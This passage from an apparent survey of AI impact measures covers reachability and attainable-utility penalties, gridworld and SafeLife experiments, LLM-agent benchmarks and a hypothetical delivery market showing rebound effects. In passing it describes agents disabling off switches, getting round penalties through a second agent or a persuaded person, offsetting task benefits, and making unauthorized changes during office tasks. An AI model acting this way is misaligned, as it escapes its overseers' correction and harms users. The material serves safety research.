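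Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to outweigh other side effects. Many tasks have no finished state that could earn such a reward, and an agent that keeps collecting points after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They propose a causal diagram of the task instead, so that the agent leaves the consequences of its goal alone but can still undo everything else. This works only if someone can draw the diagram, and Lindner and colleagues regard offsetting as unsolved.

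Doing nothing isn't always safe. A self-driving car that stops steering on a motorway will probably crash. A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the penalty overlooks any damage that a crash would have caused anyway. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, the car could spill its passenger's coffee without penalty because the crash would have spilled it too. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline for a car, but designers would then need a different baseline for each kind of task, which a general measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

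### Measuring the deviation

The simplest deviation measure is based on how hard it would be to return to the baseline. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It is 1 if the agent is already in y, falls as y takes longer to reach, and is 0 if the agent can never reach y. The "unreachability" penalty is 1 − R(s; b), where s is the current state and b is the baseline state. Any irreversible act raises this penalty to its maximum of 1, so a robot that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking another hundred.

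Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to distinguish large damage from small. It asks how many states the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach, or can reach only more slowly:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum covers every possible state x, and |S| is the number of states. Suppose a room has 10 vases and its state depends only on which of them are intact, which gives 1,024 possible states. A robot that has broken nothing can reach all of them. After it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the 512 states in which that vase is intact. Ignoring travel time, the deviation is 0.5. A second broken vase raises it to 0.75 and a third to 0.875. Each broken vase adds half as much to the deviation as the one before, so the tenth adds only about 0.001.

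The example also shows that the measure weights all states equally, although people care far more about some than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning each state's weight from human feedback. They also concede that nobody can compute the exact measure for anything much more complex than a small grid, because it compares every state with every other.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random and need not include what people really want. For each goal i, Q_i(a) is the most reward the agent could eventually earn if it took action a now and then pursued that goal, with later rewards counting for less. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty is

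d = Σ |Q_i(a) − Q_i(∅)| / Σ Q_i(∅)

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the robot does nothing. Breaking the vase reduces the value of "arrange flowers" to 0 and "sweep the floor" to 9. It raises "reach the window" to 11, because the vase no longer blocks the way. The sizes of the changes add up to 12 and the original values add up to 30, so d is 12/30, or 0.4. The measure is based on the idea that an action that disrupts many unrelated goals will probably also disrupt the goal the designer intended, even if the designer never wrote it down.

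Because the formula takes absolute values, it penalizes gains in ability as much as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains to discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that expects its operators to shut it down can improve its prospects on every goal by disabling the switch, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalize this. However, penalizing gains also discourages useful changes, as Krakovna and colleagues note.

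Even this version can fail without a rollout. For example, an auxiliary goal might give 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with each later point worth 0.4% less than the one before. Staying on forever is then worth 250. If the agent does nothing now but can still disable the switch on the next step, the value it can attain is 249. Disabling the switch immediately therefore changes the value by only 1, whereas comparing it with being shut down would give a difference of 250.

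The future-tasks approach of Krakovna and colleagues comes from the thought that side effects matter because people may want something else done later in the same place. It adds a reward instead of subtracting a penalty. In a world without randomness, the extra reward is

β × D × Σ F(i) × γ^max(n_i, m_i)

Here F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i, n_i is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from the actual state, and m_i is the number it would need from the baseline. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and β sets the weight of future tasks. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that.

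If a task would take 10 steps from the baseline and γ is 0.99, its term is 0.99^10, or 0.904. If the agent has made a mess and now needs 14 steps, the term falls to 0.869. If it has broken something the task requires, the term is 0. But if it has made the task easier and needs only 6 steps, the term stays at 0.904. This cap prevents interference. Without it, a robot would take the sushi from the customer in case a later task involved sushi. The cap ensures that a task that would have been impossible from the baseline adds nothing, so the robot gains no reward by taking the sushi.

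Krakovna and colleagues proved that in a world without chance events, the capped version gives no incentive to interfere and produces the same incentives as relative reachability. The comparison is harder when chance is involved. If a visitor has a 10% probability of knocking over a vase, the robot should not prevent the accident when it would have happened anyway, and should not break the vase itself when the visitor would have left it standing. That requires comparing each outcome with what would have happened under the same chance events, rather than with an average, and it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

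All of these measures track what the agent itself can still do. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call such measures "indexical". This matters for rebound because an agent that makes a service cheaper may leave all of its own options intact while other people's use of the service, and the harm that use does to third parties, changes considerably. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes a similar point about attainable utility and future tasks. It proposes first limiting harm to the people affected, then letting the agent pursue its own objective only within that limit.

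An agent can also get around an indexical measure that discourages it from becoming more capable by building a second agent, or persuading a person, to do the work. Naiff and Goel explain that this workaround doesn't directly defeat measures that penalize only losses of ability, such as relative reachability, but that a sufficiently powerful agent could do great damage under them and still keep its options open.

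None of these formulas separates good changes from bad ones by itself. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and receives a penalty for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of oxygen. Adjusting λ doesn't help, because a high value makes the AI shut down the plant, and a low one still leads it to choose the toxic reaction. The penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a free way to do so. A designer can choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people value, but then faces the problem of specifying those values correctly again.

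### Comparing the world with and without the AI

The oldest of these proposals, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017; dated 2015), also comes closest to counting economic feedback. Its baseline is the world in which nobody ever successfully turned the AI on. The paper describes each possible world with millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange or the electricity consumption of a whole county. The AI should leave the probabilities of these values roughly as they would have been in the baseline world.

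Let X be the event that the AI comes on, ¬X the event that it doesn't, and V a particular combination of values for all the variables. The penalty is the largest difference in probability for any combination:

d = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

The AI estimates the penalty itself, so nobody has to measure the variables. Unlike reachability, the comparison includes all the effects of turning the AI on, including other people's responses. If a cheaper service led customers to use more electricity, the county's total would include the increase. A measure with suitable variables could therefore register rebound if the AI can predict it.

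Armstrong and Levinstein use probabilities to measure impact because small actions can have large but unpredictable results. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob because of the apricots and so decides an election. The breakfast shouldn't count as high impact, since many other small things could have swung such a close vote. Most later measures compare specific states instead. Lindner and colleagues explain that in chaotic environments, even an ordinary movement eventually leads to a very different world, so every action carries a heavy penalty and the agent does nothing. If the designer lowers the penalty's weight, λ, until the agent acts, the penalty may no longer prevent real damage. The problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting consequences. Lindner and colleagues recommend returning to probabilities, but as of 2021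 nobody had built a working measure that used them.

The exact formula can miss large economic changes. Suppose the only variable is a county's electricity use, which without the AI has a 10% chance of falling into each of ten bands. If the AI pushed consumption into ten different, much higher bands, each also with a 10% chance, the largest difference in any band's probability would be only 10 percentage points. With billions of variables, every combination is so improbable that the penalty could stay near zero while the whole economy shifted. The formula is better at detecting an AI that forces the world into one particular outcome. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for other ways of comparing the probabilities, and Naiff and Goel restate the idea as the expected size of the largest change in any single variable. That version would detect the shift in electricity use, but someone would have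 to decide how many kilowatt-hours matter as much as a point on the stock exchange.

Choosing the variables also requires judgement. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument about an AI whose actions unbalance the Earth very slightly, so that in a billion years the planets are far from where they would otherwise have been. Killing every human would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by displaced mass.

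An AI that changes nothing is useless, so Armstrong and Levinstein looked for ways to exempt the intended effect. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and its owners later announce that the advice was good. The measure then compares worlds in which the AI made a successful recommendation with worlds in which a random choice succeeded. The owners' new wealth is the same in both, so it carries no penalty. However, this exemption would remove rebound from the measure if it were applied to efficiency. If the intended effect is that cars burn 20% less petrol per kilometre, the comparison world also contains efficient cars and the extra driving they cause.

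Whether to exempt such consequences is a matter of values. The article *low impact* treats some economic effects of curing cancer as acceptable, including lower hospital incomes and a larger population, but not a release of radioactivity from a nuclear plant that an AI has shut down. According to the article, a generic measure of size is unlikely to separate the two kinds of effect. This reasoning resembles the welfare objection to treating rebound as harm.

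At the end of their paper, Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. This could happen with one of their variables, a county's electricity consumption, which they accept only if the AI's own use is likely to be too small to notice among normal fluctuations. If 1,000 AIs each raised the county's consumption by 0.01%, none would make a noticeable difference, but together they would raise it by 10%.

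Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, which they call a patch rather than a principled solution. This could stop AIs from planning around one another, but it wouldn't increase the 0.01% figure. Elsewhere in the paper, they deliberately use a similar indifference to produce a large joint effect. Two AIs each supply one coordinate for a laser that has to deflect an asteroid. Each AI acts as though the other is switched off. In that case the laser would miss, so the AI's own coordinate would have no effect. Both therefore count as low-impact, even though together they deflect the asteroid from the Earth.

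Substitution between agents causes a related error. In a problem that *low impact* credits to Armstrong, two AIs share a task, and either would do all of it if the other stopped. Each calculates that the work would get done without it and so concludes that it has almost no impact, even if their combined effect is large. Any of Jevons's ironmasters could likewise have said that someone else would build the extra furnace.

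### From a fixed penalty to an adjustable one

All of these designs need a value for λ. A cautious designer might start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this is not especially safe. The designer could lower λ a million times without result, and the next step could skip the useful range and produce dangerous behaviour. There may be no useful range at all, if even the news that the AI had done something would change the world too much.

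Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the fixed λ with one that changes as the system works. Their penalty has the form of attainable utility preservation, but in place of auxiliary goals it uses scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models or simple safety checks. For each possible action, it adds up how far each overseer's score differs from the score for a cautious default, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The system takes the action with the highest value after subtracting λ times this penalty. It then observes how much harm resulted, on a scale from 0 to 1, and updates λ:

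new λ = old λ + η × (harm − α)

Here α is the average rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 5% and η is 0.1, an action that does full harm raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless actions cancel one harmful one, so the adjustments balance when one action in 20, or 5%, is harmful.

Overman and Bayati prove that average harm over T actions is at most

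α + [(λ* − λ₀)/η + 1]/T

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ* is a value high enough to make the system always choose the default. If λ₀ is 0 and λ* is 2, average harm over the first 1,000 actions can't exceed 7.1%, and the limit approaches 5% as the system continues. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. The designer no longer has to guess λ, but does have to choose α, which is easier to interpret.

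The proof assumes that the default action is harmless, which is not true for a car on a motorway. It also assumes that the system learns how much harm each action causes. A delay of up to D actions in learning this adds D/T to the limit after T actions, so with a delay of 500 actions the limit after the first 1,000 would be 57.1% instead of 7.1%. Rebound effects make this second assumption hard to meet, because drivers take years to respond fully and nobody can trace a change in the world oil price to one car. Overman and Bayati add that a method based on average rates is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

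Other recent work uses parts of the older proposals for different purposes. Turner extended attainable utility preservation into research on power-seeking in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses a baseline similar to inaction to judge how badly a system performs, rather than how much it changes its environment. OpenAI relies on written instructions for its commercial models. Its Model Spec (2025), which sets out how those models should behave, lists controlling side effects among the ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes. *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls for particular care when an agent has to fill in the details of a task itself.

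Researchers have also applied explicit penalties to teams of language-model agents. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) concerns agents that do favours for one team at the expense of another that isn't present. Penalizing harmful favours reduced the harm, but partly because the agents did fewer favours of any kind.

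## Experiments with impact measures

Researchers have tested impact measures mainly in gridworlds, small grids on which a simulated robot moves one square at a time. Each gridworld contains a shortcut that a good penalty should keep the robot from taking. For their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues paired the three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility, and tested the combinations in four gridworlds.

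The sushi gridworld is the conveyor-belt example described earlier. The robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and on the way it can go around the dish or push it off the belt. Both routes take the same number of moves, so the robot gains nothing by interfering, and without a penalty it usually leaves the dish alone. It pushed the dish off the belt when the penalty combined the starting-state baseline with either relative reachability or attainable utility. Unreachability passed with that baseline only because the robot can never get back to the starting state, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't affect what the robot does.

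The vase gridworld is the example of offsetting. The robot earns points for lifting a vase off a belt. It has 20 moves in all, so it has time to put the vase back.

In the third gridworld, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer path pushes the box to the right, and the robot can later push it back but ends up on the other side of it. Neither path lets the robot return exactly to the starting state, so the unreachability penalty is the same for both and the robot takes the shorter one.

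The last gridworld has an off switch that ends the attempt before the robot reaches its goal, unless the robot disables it.

| Gridworld | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Only unreachability passed | All passed | All passed |
| Vase | All passed | Only versions that ignore reversible changes clearly passed | All passed |
| Box | All passed except unreachability | All passed except unreachability | All passed except unreachability |
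| Off switch | All passed | Relative reachability and attainable utility passed only if they also penalized gains | Not tested |

Relative reachability and attainable utility did best with the stepwise baseline, passing all three tests in which Krakovna and colleagues used that baseline. These are best-case results because, for each combination, the researchers picked the penalty weight that scored highest on a hidden measure of good behaviour, which a designer would not have in practice. They also gave the robot a perfect simulator of what would happen if it did nothing.

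In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-tasks reward on similar gridworlds and on a puzzle in which boxes stand between the robot and two or three coins. The robot got every box stuck without this reward, but got none stuck in the two-box puzzle when the reward was added. With three boxes, the exact calculation of the reward ran out of memory, and a neural network approximation still left about one box stuck per attempt.

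### Larger worlds in SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules determine which squares of a grid are alive. An empty square comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living square dies unless it has two or three. Small disturbances can therefore spread a long way.

The agent earns points for building patterns on blue squares or removing red ones. Green patterns earn it nothing and are fragile, so a careless agent destroys them in passing. The side-effect score compares the green squares after the agent has finished with those in a run where it never acted. Two runs can differ by chance, so the score averages 1,000 states from each. It then measures how far living squares would have to move to turn one average into the other.

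Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a penalty for every square that differed from its starting state. The table gives results as percentages of the maximum possible. Yellow squares appear at random in some levels, and a score of about 10% for them means the agent hardly disturbed them.

| Task | Penalty per square | Task completed | Damage to green | Change to yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
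| Build patterns | 0 | 48% | 35% | – |
| Build patterns | 1 | 42% | 21% | – |
| Build patterns | 2 | 27% | 13% | – |
| Remove patterns | 0 | 76% | 27% | – |
| Remove patterns | 1 | 70% | 19% | – |
| Remove patterns | 2 | 53% | 10% | – |
| Remove patterns amid random growth | 0 | 76% | 28% | 9% |
| Remove patterns amid random growth | 0.5 | 70% | 23% | 91% |
| Remove patterns amid random growth | 1.5 | 1% | 1% | 11% |

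In static levels, the penalty made the agent safer but worse at its task. In levels with random growth, a small penalty slightly reduced the damage to green patterns but led the agent to wipe out nearly all the yellow ones, because new growth moved the world away from its starting state. This is the sushi problem on a larger scale. With a penalty three times as high, the agent was safe but useless at its task.

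*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) replaced this penalty with attainable utility preservation. SafeLife has billions of possible states, far too many for the original method. The agent therefore explored at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. Maximizing that number was the only auxiliary goal. The table compares the resulting agent with one trained the same way but without a penalty.

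| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green squares | Higher | 28% of the unpenalized agent's |
| Build patterns, more green squares | Lower | 63% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns amid random growth | 111% of the unpenalized agent's | 39% |

The last row is the most impressive, because an agent with the starting-state penalty usually earned no reward on that task. Surprisingly, a penalty increased reward, and Turner and colleagues suspect that it did so by helping the agent learn faster.

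The size of the improvement is less certain. When the researchers repeated the easiest task with other randomly generated levels, the same settings cut side effects only to just over half. They mostly tested agents on the levels used for training. Using more than two auxiliary goals worked poorly, for reasons they could not explain, and a much higher penalty weight made the agent stop moving. They also warn that an agent may have distant effects that do not change its own ability to achieve the auxiliary goals, and rebound is usually an effect of this kind.

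### Tests with other agents

SafeLife 1.0 has no tasks for several agents, and the measures above track only what one agent can still do. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) instead gave an agent a share of the rewards that others could expect. They tested it in a gridworld where two agents each have to collect materials, unlock a factory with the only key, build a box and leave. Every step carries a one-point penalty.

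If the first agent gives no weight to the second, it keeps the key. It scores −24, and the second agent, unable to finish, scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the second's by 90, so the first agent returns it if the weight is above 1/90. If the weight is above 1, it also lets the second agent go first. This changes their scores from −25 and −33 to −33 and −25, and the total stays at −58.

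In another example, someone else would cause the harm. One agent loses 20 points whenever anybody walks through its garden, which lies on the shortest path to the exit. A second agent walks around the garden if it gives this loss a weight of 1. At a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence to keep out the next agent too, which then has to take the longer way. Such a measure could in principle register rebound, because it counts how other people's later behaviour affects third parties. But the agent has to know what everyone wants and how they will act, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues did not address how to obtain realistic information of this kind.

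In the test where both agents move at once, the second agent also follows a fixed rule. It waits for the key if it has to, but it never learns or changes its goal.

In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) studied harm from joint action. For example, one warehouse robot carrying a large shelf can pass through a corridor without trouble, but several at once block it for human workers. In their method, each robot first plans its own task. A central monitor then scores the combined plan and divides the penalty, assigning larger shares to robots that could have reduced the harm more by changing what they carry. The robots then plan again, putting their tasks first and reducing their penalties where they can.

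They simulated a warehouse, a kitchen and underwater robots near coral, with up to 100 robots. Their method reduced the penalty more than the alternatives did, even when only half of the robots changed their plans. They also tried it with two real robots on a route where some harm was unavoidable:

| Method | Share of states with side effects |
|---|---|
| No mitigation | 40% |
| Comparing each robot's effect with its best alternative | 39% |
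| Considerate agents, adapted for several robots | 47% |
| Blame assignment | 10% |

Rustagi and Saisubramanian attribute the poor result for considerate agents to the small number of robots, which lowers the joint penalty and makes each robot less careful. The standard deviations are about 5 percentage points, so the differences among the first three rows could be noise, but the improvement from blame assignment is clear.

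The simulated penalty fits the idea of joint harm less well. It grows with the logarithm of the number of robots, so each robot adds less than the one before. Congestion on the bridges in the navigation example works the other way, because each extra car delays more drivers than the last.

The method also assumes that no robot's actions affect another robot's movements or task reward. This makes planning much easier but rules out rebound, in which one system's success makes an activity cheaper for others. The central monitor has to know in advance, or learn from people, which combinations cause harm.

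### Tests on language-model agents

Newer tests use language models that operate software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SABench, a set of 201 office tasks that records every change an agent makes without the user's authorization. Across 11 leading models, such changes occurred in 15.2% of runs. They also occurred in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, so a benchmark that checked only the goal would have missed them. The rate was highest for ambiguous requests, but it was still 8.4% in tasks with other kinds of trap. Errors were more common when one record or tool depended on another.

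SABench detects damage that a user would recognize as a mistake, but it would miss the restaurant problem described earlier, because each assistant that books five tables may have its user's permission.

Overman and Bayati tested their adjustable penalty on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can earn points by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, chose the actions, and five copies of a weaker model scored them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in each of two games.

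| Target rate of violations | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |

Violations stayed close to the targets in both games. Limiting violations lowered reward only slightly in the first game unless the target was strict, but in the second even the loosest target lowered it by about a fifth. The test conditions favoured the method. Sonnet 4.5 also judged which actions were violations, and the cautious default was whichever action it had assigned the fewest violations, so the default was harmless by definition, as the method's proof requires. The system also learned of each violation immediately.

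In a separate test on 300 software repairs, the rate of harmful patches came within 4 percentage points of every target, but a 5% target cut the share of repairs that worked from 29% to 14%.

Overman and Bayati also compared their method with a fixed attainable-utility penalty in a gridworld where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. An agent harms the animals on any square it enters. In a 70-step summer run, the adjustable penalty led to 61 harms and the fixed one to 88. In winter, the adjustable penalty led to 55 harms and the fixed one to 19, because the adjustable penalty relaxed and the agent explored more. Overman and Bayati call this the correct trade-off, since each square holds fewer animals in winter. But the harm count already reflects the lower density, and over the two runs the adjustable penalty led to more harms than the fixed one, 116 compared with 107.

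*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies settings closer to an economy. One task examines collusion among agents that compete repeatedly in a market for identical goods. Another examines agents that share limited computing power and ask for more than they need. Neither is about new demand for a service that has become cheaper.

### Whether rebound could occur in these tests

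An experiment can show whether an impact measure registers rebound only if rebound can occur in the experiment. Other people or agents must be able to change their behaviour, and the system must be able to lower a price or reduce something else that discourages use, such as waiting time. New users must be free to join when this happens, and the test must last long enough for them to do so.

| Test | Other decision-makers | Prices | Entry of new users | Time for a response |
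|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | A customer who always eats the dish | No | No | No |
| Vase, box, off switch and coins | None | No | No | No |
| SafeLife | None | No | No | Up to 1,000 steps, but nobody to respond |
| Factory with one key | One other agent | No | No, the second agent comes regardless | Until both have finished |
| Warehouse, kitchen and coral | Up to 100 robots | No | No | Robots replan after the penalty |
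| SABench | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |
| Text adventures | Scripted characters | None that respond to demand | No | 100 steps, with scripted responses |
| Software repairs | Only the reviewers | No | No | No, each repair is separate |
| Seasonal animals | None | No | No, numbers follow the seasons | Up to 1,000 steps, but nobody to respond |
| Market for identical goods | Competing agents | Yes | Not part of the collusion risk | Repeated rounds |

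None of the penalty tests includes prices that respond to demand or users who join because something has become cheaper. In the simple theory of rebound, this amounts to setting the price elasticity of demand to zero, which makes rebound zero too. A measure that could detect rebound would then score no better than one that could not. The successes of relative reachability and attainable utility in these tests are therefore not evidence about whether they can detect rebound.

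In one failure, SafeLife's agent was penalized when the world moved away from its starting state, so it cleared away yellow growth. An agent with the same penalty in a market would have a reason to turn away new customers, even those whose purchases harm nobody.

Longer tests would not be enough to reveal rebound. A stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects, as in the example of the door on a windy day, but none of the gridworlds tests this. The perfect simulator would also be much harder to replace in a market, where predicting the result of doing nothing requires predicting what customers will buy.

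Adding more agents would not be enough to test for rebound either, because the test needs users who decide how much of a service to use after they see what it costs. The second agent in the factory has a goal of exactly one box, however easy the first agent makes it to build one.

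## A delivery market as a test case, and remedies that cover the whole market

The published tests leave out customers who respond to a lower price, but a constructed example can include them. All the market figures in the example are hypothetical.

A national online shop sends parcels through 1,000 depots. Each depot serves its own area, makes 1,000 deliveries a day and runs an AI agent that plans routes and driving speeds. A delivery costs $10, of which $3 pays for two litres of diesel. The shop charges all customers the average cost across the depots, and the price elasticity of demand is 1.5.

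Every agent then cuts fuel per delivery by 20%, to 1.6 litres. Fuel is 30% of the cost, so the price falls by 6%, to $9.40. Deliveries rise by 9.7% (0.94^(−1.5) = 1.097). Total fuel use therefore falls by 12.2% instead of 20% (0.8 × 1.097 = 0.878), so rebound is 39%.

Suppose instead that the agents cut every cost by 20%, including labour and maintenance. The price falls to $8 and fuel use rises.

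| | Price | Deliveries per day | Fuel per day (litres) | Change in fuel | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.00 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | – | – |
| Agents save fuel only | $9.40 | 1,097,000 | 1,756,000 | −12.2% | 39% |
| Agents cut every cost | $8.00 | 1,398,000 | 2,236,000 | +11.8% | 159% |

A test of fuel per delivery at any depot would give the same result in both cases. The cut in the other costs turns a saving into backfire, and someone testing fuel use would have no reason to measure those costs. Parking is another harm to consider. Every delivery needs a stop at the kerb, so even the agents that save fuel cause 9.7% more parked vans.

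### One depot under each impact measure

An impact measure needs a baseline. The old route plan is a more sensible baseline than doing nothing, which would leave 1,000 parcels undelivered. To test whether a measure registers rebound, one can calculate its penalty twice, first assuming that customers never change their orders and then assuming a demand elasticity of 1.5. If the two penalties are equal, the measure doesn't register the extra demand.

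When agents save only fuel, the first depot to switch on its agent saves 400 litres and $600 a day. That lowers the average cost of a delivery by $0.0006, which brings in about 90 extra orders a day. The depot itself gets 0.09 extra orders a day, and the other depots burn about 180 litres delivering the rest.

| Measure | Penalty if orders never change | Penalty if elasticity is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
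| Unreachability | 0 | 0 |
| Relative reachability | 0 | 0 |
| Attainable utility | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Future tasks | No reward lost | No reward lost |
| World with and without the AI, by national fuel use | At most 0.0040 | At most 0.0022 |
| World with and without the AI, by number of deliveries | 0 | At most 0.0018 |

For the first four measures, the agent's model covers only its own vans, fuel and parcels. The agent can return to the old plan the next morning, so it has made nothing unreachable. Tomorrow's parcels take no longer to deliver than before, so the future-tasks reward doesn't change. Attainable utility does give a penalty, but it penalizes the wrong thing, which is the agent's ability to drive farther on a tank. If three auxiliary goals are each worth 10 and one is to drive as far as possible on a tank, that goal's value rises to 12.5 and the penalty is 2.5/30, regardless of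 how many parcels people order.

The last two rows apply Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison, assuming that national fuel use and deliveries each vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 2%. If the variable is fuel, rebound nearly halves the penalty, because the extra deliveries bring fuel use back towards the baseline. A rebound of 100% would remove the penalty. The measure counts the extra demand as an impact only if the variables include deliveries, and even then the number is tiny.

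### Three reasons for the miss

The simplest reason is that the agent's model leaves out customers. Adding them needn't be hard. Lindner and colleagues say that an agent forecasting demand for online sales shouldn't model each potential customer separately when broader aggregates would do, and a single elasticity is such an aggregate. The simulation also has to run long enough. The usual inaction rollout would simulate one efficient morning at the depot and then a return to the old routes, which would hardly affect anyone's orders. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead, which here would mean efficient routes every day.

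Even with a perfect model of demand, a limit on each agent's impact can miss the combined effect, as in the earlier example of a county's electricity use. A rule that ignores changes below 0.1% would miss the 180 litres, which are 0.009% of national fuel use. But the extra deliveries caused by all 1,000 agents use about 156,000 litres, or 7.8% of the old total.

One of Armstrong and Levinstein's alternative measures has the same weakness, but more severely. It defines impact by how much data an observer would need to tell whether the AI had been switched on, using a tenfold ratio of probabilities as the threshold. If each day's fuel total varies independently, detecting one agent from these totals would take about 200 years, while detecting all 1,000 would take a day. The time needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so dividing a deployment into small pieces makes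 each piece almost undetectable.

The remaining reason is that each agent's baseline takes the other 999 agents as given. Once they are all running, an agent that estimates the effect of switching itself off compares 1,097,260 deliveries with about 1,097,155. Nearly all the growth is included in both figures, so the comparison misses it. This matters little in this market, because the agents' individual effects add up to roughly the right total. It matters far more if every customer can choose among several depots and competition keeps the price at an efficient depot's cost. If one agent is switched off, customers still pay $9.40 elsewhere. Each agent then correctly calculates that it has no effect on demand, although the agents together have raised it by 9.7%.

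The table shows how much extra fuel the agents would count in total as a designer repairs these faults one after another.

| Repairs made | One shared price | Competing depots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 litres | 0 litres |
| Customers in the model | 0 | 0 |
| Customers in the model, no limit | 168,000 | 0 |
| Customers in the model, no limit, baseline without any of the agents | 156,000 | 156,000 |

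### A penalty that registers rebound

With all three repairs, an ordinary linear penalty works. If each litre of diesel does 30 cents of harm to other people, an agent's penalty is 30 cents times its share of the 156,000 litres, or about $47 a day. The penalty would be zero if customers never changed their orders, so it passes the test that the others failed.

The penalty has to be linear in the extra fuel. Then, if 10,000 small depots replaced the 1,000 large ones, each depot's penalty would be a tenth as large and the total would stay the same. If the penalty rose with the square of the extra fuel, the combined penalty for 1,000 agents assessed separately would be only a thousandth of the penalty for one agent that ran all the depots.

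The existing formulas could include such a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues show that relative reachability and attainable utility are both weighted sums of changes in some "source of value", such as the states an agent can reach. A designer could make clean air in the delivery area the source of value and count only losses. But no depot has all the information an agent needs to calculate its $47: the elasticity of demand, how costs turn into prices, the number of other agents, what they do, and the harm from a litre of diesel.

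### When the penalty works too well

An agent charged for the demand it induces has a reason to save less fuel. The first agent saves $600 a day and causes 180 litres of extra fuel use elsewhere. At 30 cents a litre, its penalty is only $54, so it still saves the fuel. But a cautious designer might set the penalty rate far above the estimated harm. Above $3.33 a litre, the agent does better keeping the old routes, even though the new ones lower national fuel use by 220 litres.

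At any positive weight, the agent would do even better if it could save the fuel and keep the price at $10. If all the depots did this, customers would miss out on a gain of about $628,000 a day. About $600,000 of that would go to the depots as profit. The other $28,000, which customers would have gained from the extra deliveries, would go to nobody. Preventing those deliveries is worthwhile overall only if a litre of fuel does more than 18 cents of harm.

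Holding orders down through poor service is worse. If the agents make customers wait so long that a $9.40 delivery is no more attractive than a $10 one used to be, orders stay at a million a day and the agents avoid the penalty. But the whole $628,000 is lost to prevent $47,000 of harm. An agent rewarded for low fuel use per delivery loses nothing when a customer gives up, so it has no reason to choose the less wasteful method.

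Like offsetting, this behaviour gets closer to the baseline by undoing the benefit of the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the agent ask the designer for guidance when the penalty is high, instead of subtracting the penalty from the reward. That would help with a decision that one person can judge, but it is less useful when the person asked is a depot manager who knows no more than the agent does about national demand.

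### Taxes on the harmful resource

A tax on diesel avoids all three reasons the agent misses the harm. The depot pays the tax on every litre, so the agent needs no model of customers, no effect is too small to count, and nobody has to estimate what would have happened without the agents. Customers then pay for the harm through the price of delivery.

| Policy | Price | Deliveries per day | Fuel per day (litres) | Change in fuel |
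|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel-saving agents, tax of 30 cents a litre | $9.88 | 1,018,000 | 1,629,000 | −18.5% |
| Fuel-saving agents, tax of 37.5 cents | $10.00 | 1,000,000 | 1,600,000 | −20% |
| Cost-cutting agents, tax of 30 cents | $8.48 | 1,281,000 | 2,049,000 | +2.4% |
| Cost-cutting agents, cap of 2 million litres | $8.62 | 1,250,000 | 2,000,000 | 0% |

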